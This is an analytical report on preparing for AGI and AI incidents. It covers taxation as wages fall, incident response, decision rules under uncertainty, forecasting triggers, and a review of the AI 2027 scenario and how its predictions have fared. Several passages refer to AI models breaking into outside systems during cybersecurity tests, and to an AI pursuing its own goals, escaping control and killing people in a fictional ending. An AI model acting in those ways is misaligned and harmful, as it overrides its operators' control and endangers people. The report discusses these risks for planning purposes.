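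The players in 1995 broadly agreed that shutting down infrastructure would not be an effective defence against a cyberattack, and some doubted that it was even possible in a crisis. Thirty years later, all four Robot Insurgency groups wanted to shut down machines and disconnect infrastructure, although they also doubted that the government could do it. The later groups faced a different attacker, so both judgements could be right. Finding out would take a different kind of test, in which a power company and its engineers try disconnecting part of a real system and see how long they can keep the hospitals running.

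## Planning for before and after AGI, and before and after an incident

AI preparedness can mean preparing for an incident or preparing for AGI, and neither replaces the other. A power company might prepare for an incident by practising how to keep hospitals running through a cyberattack, but this wouldn't help a finance ministry prepare for AGI by working out how to replace its wage taxes.

### A level of ability and an event

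Pre-AGI planning means deciding what governments and firms must do before AI can do most human work, while post-AGI planning means designing arrangements for an economy in which it already does. AI will probably reach that level gradually. If an accounts department hands ten more tasks to AI each year, no one can say which day its work became automated, and electricians may still be doing all of their own work at that point.

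Economists can plan today for the periods both before and after AGI. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, describe a September 2025 conference at which they asked economists to assume that transformative AI existed and work out what followed. Pascual Restrepo concluded that wages might move towards the cost of the computing power that could do the same work, which raises the post-AGI question of what people would live on. Manning and Aguirre instead studied today's American workforce and counted 7.2 million people, mainly in clerical and administrative jobs, who are highly exposed to AI and poorly placed to adapt. Pre-AGI planning can address where these people could work next.

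Pre-incident planning means preventing, detecting and preparing for a serious AI event, and post-incident planning means responding to and recovering from one. An incident usually has a date and can happen at any level of AI capability. In the summer of 2026, for example, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the four cases.

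The two distinctions combine into four kinds of planning:

| | Before an incident | After an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Before AGI | Test a bank's AI before letting it move money | Have staff process the payments by hand |
| After AGI | Limit how many essential services depend on one model | Restore services that no employee knows how to run |

A plan can prepare a country for AGI but not for an incident, or the reverse. Suppose a country introduces a basic income in time for AGI, but a faulty update then stops the AI that sends out the payments. Everyone who lives on them loses their income on the same day. Another country might have excellent emergency teams that handle every incident, while wages fall by 3 percent a year. After ten years wages would be 26 percent lower, but the decline would never have been sudden enough for anyone to call the emergency teams.

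AGI would also make recovery harder. A bank that automated its payments last year can still ask the people who used to process them to step in. Ten years later, most of them will have left or forgotten how to do the work. The bank could keep some staff in practice, but it would be paying them for work the AI normally does better, so competitors that skipped the expense would have lower costs.

### What can wait for better AI

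Some problems of a world with AGI will be easier to solve once AGI can help. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, ask which ones can wait until then. They define AGI as AI that outperforms at least 90 percent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, which is less demanding than the definition used here. They expect AI that can replace human researchers to produce a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years. They think this is more likely than not to happen this century and may well begin within a decade.

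Some people who share these expectations would prepare only by working on alignment, which means making AI pursue the goals people intend. They reason that a badly misaligned superintelligence would take over and make every other plan irrelevant, while people could ask an aligned one to solve everything else.

MacAskill and Moorhouse partly agree. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, a laboratory gains little by searching for more drugs by hand, except for the years before the AI arrives. They would also leave most preparation for nanotechnology until later, though they want a few people to become experts in it now. But they give several reasons why other problems can't wait:

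- **The problem may come first.** A group could use AI of intermediate ability to seize control of a country. Any superintelligence built there later would probably answer to that group, so nobody else could ask it to restore the balance of power.
- **The solution may take years.** Countries negotiate treaties slowly, politicians serve fixed terms, and the people who will make the largest decisions need time to learn the subject.
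- **Early rules tend to last.** The last major international agreement on outer space has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.
- **People may only agree while they don't know who will win.** The United States and China could each promise to share the benefits of superintelligence if they get it first. A guaranteed 20 percent of the world's resources may be worth more to a country than a 20 percent chance of all of them, since the first 20 percent would meet its most urgent needs. Once one country has won, it has no such reason to share.

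Preparation can also determine whether governments are able to use AI's help when it arrives. MacAskill and Moorhouse noted in 2025 that British and American civil servants in sensitive areas could not easily use the best AI models. If a finance ministry needs two years to approve a new system, it would have to wait two years to use an AI that could redesign its taxes in a week.

The ministry could sort its own work in the same way. It can wait to set the exact tax rates until it knows how far the labour share has fallen, and AI could help draft the law. It needs to start early on the register of people entitled to support, because officials have to find and identify everyone on it. It also needs early political agreement to tax the owners of AI, because they will have more money and influence later.

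### Reasons to prepare less, or differently

How much needs to be settled early depends on how fast AI changes the world. If weak links hold growth back for decades, as Charles Jones expects, institutions will have time to learn by trial and error. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that little is lost if much of the preparation turns out to be unnecessary. Their example is if-then commitments, which take effect only when a particular event occurs, such as the discovery of clear evidence that an AI has a dangerous new ability. This argument works well for rules that stay on paper but poorly for a large benefits programme, which costs money every year.

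Early decisions can also be bad ones. If space law really does last for 60 years, a mistaken treaty will last that long too. A parliament that fixed the legal rights of digital minds in 2027 would know very little about what they were like. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that people in 1925 could not have foreseen the century's main challenges, and they favour measures that improve decisions in general. It is probably safer to agree on who will decide these questions, and how they can correct mistakes, before deciding them.

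A more serious problem with the agreement to share power is that it has to be made before superintelligence, but the winner would have to keep its promise afterwards, when nobody could force it to. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that making such promises credible would be very hard, and suggest that AI could help. That help might come too late, because the countries need to trust the agreement before either has the AI that would enforce it. The countries also have to be uncertain about who will win, because one that thinks it has a 60 percent chance of winning will want much more than a 20 percent share.

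One of their proposals, starting the acceleration earlier, would even reduce the time for pre-AGI planning. They suggest this could spread the acceleration over a longer period and make the fastest years more manageable. A government that needs five years to build a benefits system would lose some of those years but face a slower peak. Whether it would be better off depends on whether it would find it harder to start early or to keep up later.

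### Taxes when wages disappear

Taxation is a good test of what has to be ready before AGI. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, written for the American think tank Brookings, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) consider AI that can do essentially all valuable work, including physical work, and divide its effects into two stages. In Stage 1, people earn little from work but still account for nearly all consumption. In Stage 2, autonomous AI systems also use a growing share of resources for their own purposes.

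| Tax | Today | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | Main source | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| Consumption | Supporting | Main source | Irrelevant |
| Capital income | Supporting | Supporting | Main source |

Wage taxes fail in Stage 1 because they raise less revenue as labour's share of national income falls. With a labour share of 60 percent, a 25 percent tax on wages raises 15 percent of national income. If the labour share falls to 20 percent, the same tax raises only 5 percent, and the government would need a 75 percent tax to raise 15 percent again.

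A consumption tax reaches more people. If the tax is 25 percent, someone with $100 can buy goods worth $80 before tax, just as if the government had taken 20 percent of the $100. This holds whether the money came from wages or existing wealth. The tax also doesn't discourage saving, because it reduces what the money will buy by a fifth whether the person spends it now or in ten years. A tax on the ordinary return to capital makes later spending more expensive than spending today, so people save and invest less. Korinek and Lockwood would therefore give that tax only a supporting role in Stage 1, for example where consumption taxes are easy to evade.

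They would tax economic rents more heavily, because rents are by definition income beyond what an owner needs to keep supplying an asset. Land is the usual example. In an AI economy, rents might also come from radio spectrum, satellite orbits or datasets that nobody can reproduce. Rents are hard to distinguish from the reward for a risky investment that succeeded.

The same reasoning applies to which AI taxes suit each stage. A token tax is a charge on the text, images or other output that AI generates. In Stage 1, Korinek and Lockwood would apply it when a family pays for an AI tutor, but not when a hospital uses AI to read scans, since taxing this use would make healthcare more expensive to produce. Taxes on computing hardware and robots would discourage investment, so they belong mainly in Stage 2.

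Countries that import AI could lose corporate tax revenue, as Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* also warns. A consumption tax avoids part of the problem because governments collect it where customers live. But if the AI companies' owners live abroad, they spend most of their money there. The importing country would then be taxing the purchases of its own population, whose wages are disappearing.

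### Harvesting an economy of machines

In Stage 2, most output no longer contributes to anything people buy. Korinek and Lockwood model an extreme case in which an AI entity owns all the capital. The entity spends part of its resources on its own goals, the government takes a share τ of the rest for people to consume, and the entity reinvests what remains. The government's problem resembles that of a forest owner deciding how much to cut each year, knowing that whatever is left will grow.

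Let β be the value people place on consumption next year relative to consumption this year. If they value each percentage increase in consumption equally, the part of their lifetime welfare that depends on the tax is:

ln(τ) ÷ (1 − β) + β ln(1 − τ) ÷ (1 − β)²

The first term is the gain from taking more every year, and the second is the loss from leaving less to grow. The total is highest when τ = 1 − β. With β at 0.96, a common estimate, the best rate is 4 percent.

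This tax sounds lower than it is because it applies to the entity's whole capital, not only the year's profit. Suppose the entity starts the year with capital of 100 and has 120 after paying for its own goals. The tax takes 4.8, nearly a quarter of the growth, and leaves 115.2 for the next year.

The best rate also depends on how willing people are to accept low consumption now for more later. In a variant where they are less willing, it is about 11 percent. The government would then take nearly 13 of the 20 percentage points of growth, and the capital would grow by 7 percent a year instead of 15. After about 14 years, the lower rate would give people more. A government can't sensibly choose between these rates today because it doesn't know how fast such an economy would grow, so the rate is a good example of a decision that can wait.

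Other measures have to come before Stage 1. Korinek and Lockwood would consider public investment funds that own shares in AI companies, promises from these companies to share exceptional profits, and schemes that give everyone shares. Ownership is useful under uncertainty because it pays little if AI stalls and much more if AI replaces workers, which is when wage taxes fail. A government has to buy before everyone expects AGI, or share prices will already include the expected gains. The main drawback is that a market crash could shrink the fund when the government needed money.

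Korinek and Lockwood's full paper is more reassuring about existing institutions than their plain-language summary for policymakers. Many countries already tax consumption through value-added taxes, and corporate income tax could eventually become a tax on AI entities. The corporate income tax would need changes, because companies can usually deduct depreciation and interest, which exempts much of the ordinary return that Stage 2 would have to tax.

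Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, doubts that new taxes are the main difficulty. Most rich countries already tax both consumption and capital, so expanding these taxes would not be a great shock. Weinzierl worries more about the people who lose their careers, and about whether the public would still accept the political and economic system. Taxing the owners of AI may be worthwhile to maintain that acceptance, even if it slows growth a little.

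They also disagree about how to help. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, the government pays everyone the same amount. Weinzierl suspects that a universal income would give people without work only limited help, and suggests subsidising work that they find meaningful but that earns little. For example, a government might add $10,000 to the income of someone who earns $5,000 teaching music. Korinek and Lockwood cite research that supports tying payments to work only if people overlook some of the benefits of work when deciding whether to do it. If people already know how much they value teaching, an unconditional payment lets them choose to teach without a subsidy tied to it.

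Weinzierl's most important objection concerns Stage 2. If people still control the AI, there will be so much of everything that a slightly inefficient tax will hardly matter. If they don't, it is unclear why the AI would let anyone tax it. The 4 percent rate is therefore useful only if people have already solved the problem of control, which a tax authority can't do later.

### Before and after something goes wrong

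Planning for an incident involves different work. Suppose a government uses an AI system to pay $300 a week to each of 2 million unemployed people, and a corrupted update stops the system.

Before the incident, the agency can try to prevent it by testing every update on a copy of the system. It can set up a warning, such as an alarm that sounds if payments fall 1 percent below the previous week's. It can also keep a reserve, consisting of an offline list of recipients that staff update each month and an agreement with a bank to pay the people on it.

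After the incident, the agency first has to respond by disconnecting the system and finding out who else installed the update. Continuity means keeping the essential service going in the meantime, so the bank pays from the offline list. If 3 percent of the entries are out of date, 60,000 people get the wrong amount, but the other 1.94 million get the right amount on time. Recovery means correcting those errors, finding the cause of the incident and deciding whether to reconnect the AI.

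The bank can help afterwards only because the agency made the list beforehand. Spending everything on prevention is riskier for an agency than it may seem. Even if testing reduces the yearly chance of a failure from 10 percent to 1 percent, the chance of at least one failure in 20 years is still nearly one in five.

Since January 2026, California has required AI developers to report incidents within 15 days, and from January 2027 New York will require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Suppose the developer of the benefits system discovers the corrupted update on 1 March and the deadline runs from that day. Officials would hear by 4 March under a 72-hour rule, but might not hear until 16 March under a 15-day rule, by which time the agency could have missed two more weekly payments.

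A deadline as short as three days may require the developer to report before it knows what went wrong. A government would therefore want an early report to help it respond and a later one to help prevent the next incident. It would also need its own ways of detecting incidents, because New York's law covers only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and criminals who modify a freely available model are unlikely to file a report.

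These duties apply to today's AI, so incident planning has the advantage that nobody has to agree on whether AGI has arrived. But a government would not learn through either law that firms had stopped hiring graduates, because the AI would be working as its developers intended.

### Choosing a policy without agreed probabilities

Suppose the finance ministry can wait, build a payment system that it could expand quickly, or start a large income support programme now. Its staff estimate the loss from each option in three scenarios, counting both wasted money and hardship the government fails to prevent. All the figures are invented.

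| Option | Modest | Substantial | Extreme | Largest regret | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 4 | 20 | 17 | 0.72 |
| Scalable payment system | 1 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 1.18 |
| Large programme now | 8 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 7.66 |

If the ministry considers any loss above 7 unacceptable, only the payment system is robust, because its loss stays below that in every scenario. The ministry could also compare the options by regret, which is how much worse an option does in a scenario than the best option for that scenario. In the extreme scenario, the large programme is best, with a loss of 3. Waiting loses 20, so its regret is 17. The payment system loses 6, so its regret is 3. Under the minimax regret rule, the ministry would choose the option whose largest regret across all scenarios is smallest, which is again the payment system.

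Now suppose the ministry believes that the modest scenario has a probability of 0.90, the substantial one 0.08 and the extreme one 0.02. The expected loss from waiting is 0.08 × 4 + 0.02 × 20 = 0.72. For the payment system it is 0.90 × 1 + 0.08 × 2 + 0.02 × 6 = 1.18, so waiting is now the best choice.

Minimax regret gives a different answer because it ignores how likely each scenario is. It would still select the payment system if the extreme scenario had a probability of one in a billion. Its result also depends heavily on which scenarios the staff include. Suppose someone adds a speculative fourth scenario in which the three options lose 60, 25 and 5. The payment system's largest regret rises to 20, while the large programme's stays at 8, so the rule now selects the large programme, the ministry's most expensive option. Planners who leave out probabilities still judge how likely scenarios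 are when they decide which ones to include.

Rough probabilities can still be useful. If the substantial scenario stays at 8 percent, the payment system is better than waiting if the probability of the extreme scenario is above about 5 percent, so an expert who puts it at 1 percent should favour waiting and one who puts it at 10 percent should favour the payment system. Experts who can't agree on a number may still agree on whether it is above 5 percent, and if they can't, the ministry at least knows which question divides them.

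In the expected-loss calculation, a loss of 20 also counts as 20 times as bad as a loss of 1. A government might think it much worse, because people can borrow or sell things to get through a small loss but not a large one. If all losses are squared, so that a loss of 20 counts as 400 times as bad as a loss of 1, the payment system is clearly the better choice even if the extreme scenario has a probability of 2 percent. Someone can therefore accept the low probability and still want the payment system.

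### Policies that last across scenarios

Researchers have begun to compare real policies this way. Dynan and Elmendorf (2026), in a paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, study how different combinations of faster growth, job losses, inequality and a higher capital share would affect US federal debt. They conclude that policies that hold up across scenarios would be especially valuable. Jacobs and Imas (2026), in *Economic Policy for AGI*, review eleven policies for the DeepMind Institute, part of the AI developer Google DeepMind. They assess durability across scenarios separately from feasibility, welfare and people's control over their own lives, which is helpful because a policy could suit every scenario and still be impossible to pass or administer.

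A Google DeepMind paper also called *Economic Policy for AGI* assesses 24 policies in futures that range from mild disruption to an economy without human labour. It recommends a phased "least regret" strategy based on a negative income tax and supported by targeted industrial policy. AI agents evaluated the policies, so the ranking depends on their judgment.

A negative income tax pays people whose earnings are low. Suppose it pays $12,000 a year to someone with no earnings, and 50 cents less for each dollar earned. Someone who earns $10,000 gets $7,000, and anyone who earns $24,000 or more gets nothing. Among 100 people who each earn $50,000, the scheme pays out nothing. If five of them lose their jobs and earn nothing, it pays out $60,000 a year, and if 40 do, the total rises to $480,000 without a new law.

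The scheme is therefore a durable way to distribute money, but not to raise it. If the government funds it with a 25 percent tax on wages, losing 40 of the 100 jobs cuts revenue from $1.25 million to $750,000 just as the scheme's cost rises. It would need Korinek and Lockwood's consumption taxes or public investments to fund it.

### Indicators and triggers

An indicator is something planners measure to see which scenario they may be in. A trigger is a value of an indicator, set in advance, at which a planned response takes effect. Korinek's 2023 article lists four kinds of indicator: tests of what AI can do; investment in AI research, staff and chips; adoption of AI across the economy; and productivity and employment statistics.

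The early indicators give more warning but are less informative about jobs. A model might pass every accounting exam years before firms let it do their accounts. Employment statistics better measure what a labour ministry cares about, but by the time they change, people have already lost their jobs. Official statistics can also miss a change altogether. In a chapter that Agrawal and colleagues summarise, Coyle and Poquiz show how GDP leaves out free digital services and improvements in quality.

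In *How and when does AGI transform the economy?*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) would add a fifth kind of indicator, how well AI agents work together. A company needs people or machines that can divide up a project and fix one another's mistakes, so better individual agents may change little until they can coordinate. Imas notes that most tests don't yet measure this. He also expects AI to affect wages before it affects employment.

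If he is right, unemployment is a poor trigger. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* ties its proposals to the unemployment rate. At 10 percent, it would prioritize larger unemployment insurance and help for particular industries and basic needs. At unprecedented levels, it would turn to lasting income support and new taxes. But the company's own simulation showed that if wages adjust at once, office workers' pay can collapse while hardly any of them are unemployed. A trigger that also counted falling pay would catch this case.

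MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a trigger to mark the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. Agreeing on the definition beforehand would help because each advance may look too small to justify a response. But AI companies hold most of the evidence, and automation in a few laboratories is a poor guide to wages elsewhere. The trigger would therefore be more useful for deciding when to inspect those laboratories than when to pay workers in other fields, such as accountants.

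Triggers also produce false alarms, especially for unlikely scenarios. Suppose an indicator sounds an alarm in 90 percent of extreme futures and in 10 percent of the others. If the extreme scenario has a probability of 2 percent, only about one alarm in six is real. That is still enough to change the ministry's decision in the example above. After an alarm, the payment system has the lowest expected loss, at about 1.8, compared with 3.4 for waiting and 7.0 for the large programme.

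A trigger for government support has to come early enough to leave time to prepare. If a payment system takes two years to build, a ministry needs one trigger for starting construction and another for sending money. The first could depend on what AI can do and how many firms use it. The second could depend on pay and employment, which would make the ministry less likely to send money to people who don't need it. Using two triggers would partly address the fear among players in RAND's economic games that disruption could outpace the government's tools, and it fits the IMF workshop's call for support that can expand quickly.

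A trigger can still fail politically, because the parliament that passed it can repeal it when the payments come due. It can also become outdated if firms start replacing workers in ways that the chosen statistics don't cover. Korinek recommends that governments appoint expert teams to keep revising the scenarios and their probabilities. The most useful finding such a team could give the ministry is that the probability of the extreme scenario had risen above 5 percent.

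## How well scenarios have worked, and where the method fails

In the finance ministry's example, the best choice depended on whether the extreme scenario's probability was above or below 5 percent. Working through a scenario can change people's estimate of that probability. Experiments suggest that scenarios can make people worse at judging how likely a future is, but better at taking other futures into account.

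### How stories change judgement

In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 professional forecasters at a congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average estimate was 0.14 percent. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations, and their average was 0.47 percent. The second outcome cannot be more probable than the first, because it requires an invasion as well as the break in relations. But the invasion gave forecasters a reason for the break, which made it easier to imagine.

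Each forecaster saw only one version, so nobody could compare the two. A minister who reads one detailed story about AI usually has no shorter version to compare it with either. But people can judge the more detailed version more likely even when they see both. Tversky and Kahneman's 1983 article, *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, also describes an experiment in which 142 students read about Linda, who had cared about discrimination as a student, and 85 percent of them thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

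Philip Tetlock describes a related problem among political experts in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Specialists on Canada judged how likely various futures were, including the secession of Quebec. When they worked through detailed routes to each outcome, their probabilities added up to more than 100 percent. To use invented figures, an expert might first give secession a 30 percent chance, then imagine four ways it could happen and give each 15 percent, which raises its total to 60 percent. Experts who drew on many different ideas were usually better forecasters, but they were also more prone to this error.

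Other experiments found benefits. Paul Schoemaker's *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993) reports that business students gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working through scenarios. This is probably an improvement, because people usually make such ranges too narrow. In *Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning* (2013), Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf found that scenario planning made graduate management students less susceptible to framing, the tendency to choose differently when the same result is described as, say, 200 of 600 jobs saved or 400 lost.

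A 2015 study by Shardul Phadnis and colleagues is more relevant to governments because it tested transport professionals rather than students, who have little at stake. In its field experiments, the professionals judged long-range investments before and after considering scenarios. The scenarios did not make them more or less confident overall. They judged an investment more favorably if it did well in the scenario they had considered, and less favorably if it did badly. After considering several scenarios, they tended to prefer more flexible investments.

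These findings are compatible, since imagining one future in detail makes it seem more likely, while considering several makes people less attached to a single plan. None of the studies followed organisations for years to see whether their plans turned out better, so the evidence for benefits is limited to judgement. A ministry could still use the findings by having its staff estimate the probability of a broad outcome, such as a large fall in wage taxes by 2035, before they read any scenario. If they later divide that outcome into four ways it could happen, the four probabilities should add up to the original estimate unless the staff have learned something new.

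### AI 2027 as one dated story

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is the best-known attempt to describe the arrival of superintelligence in detail. It describes its story as a "best guess," so it is closer to a forecast than Shell's scenarios were. In the story, AI automates programming in early 2027, then AI research, and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. China steals a leading American model. After finding signs that the AI has goals of its own, a committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to slow down. In one ending they continue the race, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone. In the other they slow down, and people keep control of the AI.

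The story took more than a year to write. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, says in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, that the first draft dates from early 2024. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us*, the team drew on more than a dozen tabletop exercises and had hundreds of people review the text. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote it to make it more engaging, which helped it reach a wide audience but may have made it seem more probable.

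Lifland gives two main reasons for writing a concrete story. Readers can say which step they think is wrong, and writers have to work out how one event would lead to the next. The second benefit became clear when the team tried to write an ending in which people needed more than two or three months to make AI safe. They could not find a realistic way for the United States and China to allow that much time. The happier ending therefore depends on the problem being quick to solve, an assumption that would be easy to miss in a general statement such as "governments slow down and researchers fix the AI".

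The AI 2027 team included two endings partly to avoid seeming too confident in one. But both endings share the same history until late 2027, so the scenario offers no alternative to readers who doubt the early timetable. Marcus makes this objection in *The “AI 2027” Scenario* and adds that the story gives no probabilities for other futures. To show how unlikely the whole story is, Marcus supposes that it needs eight developments, each with a 5 percent chance. If they are independent, the chance of all eight is 0.05⁸, or about one in 26 billion.

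That calculation would make almost any detailed history look impossible, including the one that actually happens. The developments are also connected. If the first had a 5 percent chance and each of the other seven had an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all eight would be about 1 percent. Many of the details could also be wrong without changing the advice. The authors thought the specific goals they gave the AI were perhaps 10 or 20 percent likely, but a government would want to prevent an AI takeover whatever the AI's goals were.

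A scenario made of likely steps can also contain too few surprises. Suppose each month has a 3 percent chance of a major surprise, such as a war over Taiwan. A writer who always chooses the most likely outcome for each month will never include one, but the chance of at least one over 30 months is about 60 percent. Lifland thinks the team should probably have included more strange events, though critics would then have attacked each one as implausible.

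In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, Max Harms argues that surprises are more likely to delay AI than to speed it up, so the most likely arrival date for AGI comes before the median, the date by which there is an even chance that it has arrived. For example, if the chance that AGI arrives is 20 percent in 2027, 15 in 2028, 10 in 2029 and 8 in 2030, the most likely year is 2027, but the total doesn't pass 50 percent until 2030. Harms predicted that people would look back on the AI 2027 scenario as too fast, even if it had described the uncertainty correctly.

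When the authors started writing *AI 2027*, 2027 was lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI. By the time they finished, his median was 2028, but changing the date would have meant rewriting much of the story. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested reading it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning there was roughly a one in five chance of things moving at least that fast. Many readers took 2027 as the forecast anyway, and Lifland believes the title contributed to this.

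### How its predictions have fared

A scenario that gives dates can be checked against what happens, and the AI Futures Project has done this several times. For each measurable prediction, the team estimates how fast events are moving compared with the scenario. If the scenario has something happen after 10 months and it takes 15, events are moving at about 67 percent of the predicted pace. The table gives some of the predictions.

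| Prediction | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5%, up from 72% |
| Leading AI company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading American company's advantage over its rivals, late 2025 | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
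| China brings its AI projects together | Mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 |

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimated that overall progress was at roughly 65 percent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. In the scenario, the leap to superintelligence begins about 21 months after the scenario's publication. At 65 percent of that pace, it would begin after about 32 months, in late 2027, and end in mid-2029. The team's model gave later dates, mid-2028 and mid-2030, because it included a slowdown in the growth of computing power and research staff.

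The 65 percent depends on how the team combines its results. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives 75 percent, but seven of them concern computing power, so the team averaged by category instead. One prediction, about how long a programming task AI can complete, can be scored as either slightly ahead of schedule or at 66 percent of the predicted pace, because the graph the team originally published contained an error. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate to 70–90 percent. Part of the improvement may come from changing the list, because the team had dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had done badly.

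In November, the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that if METR was right, AI's contribution was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. They now expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

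Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, replies that people are reading too much into METR's report. The report is about automating AI research, but people who expect superintelligence later usually doubt that such automation would quickly produce AI that surpasses experts in every field. For example, data from outside AI research might be slow to collect. Some of the acceleration may also come from more computing power for experiments.

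Most grades of *AI 2027*'s predictions come from its own authors. The independent *AI 2027 Tracker* gives evidence for and against each prediction, but it checks its ratings against the authors' grades where possible, so the two sets of ratings are only partly independent.

The record so far supports the story's account of technology better than its account of politics. Besides the error about China, the team's largest miss was its forecast of how important the public would consider AI, though the team suspects it chose a poor survey to measure this. The story's most consequential events are political and have yet to be tested. The team starts its tabletop exercise in April 2027 because that is the last point in the story that feels close to a robust prediction. A government that trusted the forecasts of AI revenue would have little reason to place as much trust in the vote, the treaty or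 either ending.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

AI 2027 did well compared with most forecasts made around the same time. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions in October. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. When they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months.

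Todd's own forecasts underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. AI reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. More than 1,000 AI researchers were even further off in December 2024, when their median estimate for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

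Forecasts about the use of AI were closer. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7 percent. Most also correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. It would have been a serious mistake to predict the advances in mathematics and assume that unemployment would rise just as fast. This supports treating diffusion separately from AI capabilities, as the IMF workshop did.

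Todd attributes much of the error in these personal forecasts, especially the earlier ones, to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue. Todd often assumed a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. Several of Todd's misses may therefore be the same mistake repeated across different tests. If other forecasters made it too, their misses are weaker evidence that they will keep underestimating progress over the next 18 months.

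Forecasters have also been too optimistic about particular tests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of predictions for that year. According to the AI Futures Project, respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88 percent by the end of the year, but it reached only 81 percent. They underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Raising every forecast would therefore have improved the revenue forecast but made the test forecast less accurate.

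### When the real future is missing from the set

A ministry that based its scenarios on the 2024 survey might have used 2045, 2054 and 2065 as its dates for AI solving a famous mathematical problem. All three now look too late by about two decades or more. Planners can guard against this by including outliers, as the Ottawa workshop did when it kept futures its organisers considered very unlikely. But someone still has to think of each outlier, and a set with more than a few becomes too large to discuss.

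Computers can test far more futures than a workshop can. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND set out a method for this, called robust decision making, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts run a proposed policy through a model hundreds or thousands of times, changing the assumptions each time. They use software to find what the failures have in common, then revise the policy and run it again. RAND has used this method for water planning in the Colorado River basin, where nobody can give reliable probabilities for rainfall and demand decades ahead.

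A search can test combinations of inputs that the scenarios leave out. Suppose a finance ministry's tax plan fails if AI automates more than 10 percent of all work. The amount automated is the share of tasks AI affects, times diffusion, times the share of AI's work that it does without a person. Anthropic's simulation has three values for each of these inputs. In its modest, substantial and extreme scenarios, AI automates 2, 9 and 27 percent of work, so the plan fails only in the extreme one. But the values can be combined in 27 ways. For each combination of the first two inputs, the table shows how many of the three values for the last input (50, 75 and 90 percent) make the plan fail.

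| Tasks affected | 20% diffusion | 40% diffusion | 60% diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 30% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 50% | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The plan fails in nine of the 27 cases, and eight of these are less extreme than Anthropic's extreme scenario. It never fails when diffusion is 20 percent, however capable AI is. Eight of the nine failures occur when diffusion is at least 40 percent and the automated share is at least 75 percent. The ministry now knows to watch diffusion and the automated share, and can redesign its plan for cases where both are high. It will need at least a rough idea of how likely those cases are when deciding how much to spend on the new plan, but it didn't need one to find where the old plan fails.

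Researchers have tried parts of Lempert's method on AI. Kilian and colleagues used a computer to pick out scenarios from expert forecasts, which gives little protection if the experts are all wrong in the same way. Anthropic ran its simulation once for each of more than 3,000 survey respondents to show what they expected, rather than to find where a policy would fail. The AI Futures Project's model can now estimate the effect of policies that limit computing power, which is closer to what the method requires.

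A search is also limited to the futures its model can produce. Anthropic's simulation leaves out robots, so no number of runs would show them replacing electricians. An economic model fitted to past data can fail even when it includes the right factors, because people may behave differently once most jobs are at risk.

Using several models helps only if they can be wrong in different ways. In August 2026, Kokotajlo noticed that three methods of predicting when AI would automate programming gave almost the same date, and became slightly more confident. The methods used different data, namely AI's effect on programmers' speed, company revenue, and the length of tasks AI could complete. But they shared much of the same model, and Kokotajlo had chosen the settings for all three. Less than three months later, METR's report implied an acceleration that had a probability of less than 4 percent in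 the team's model, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive.

### Probabilities, revisions and sponsors

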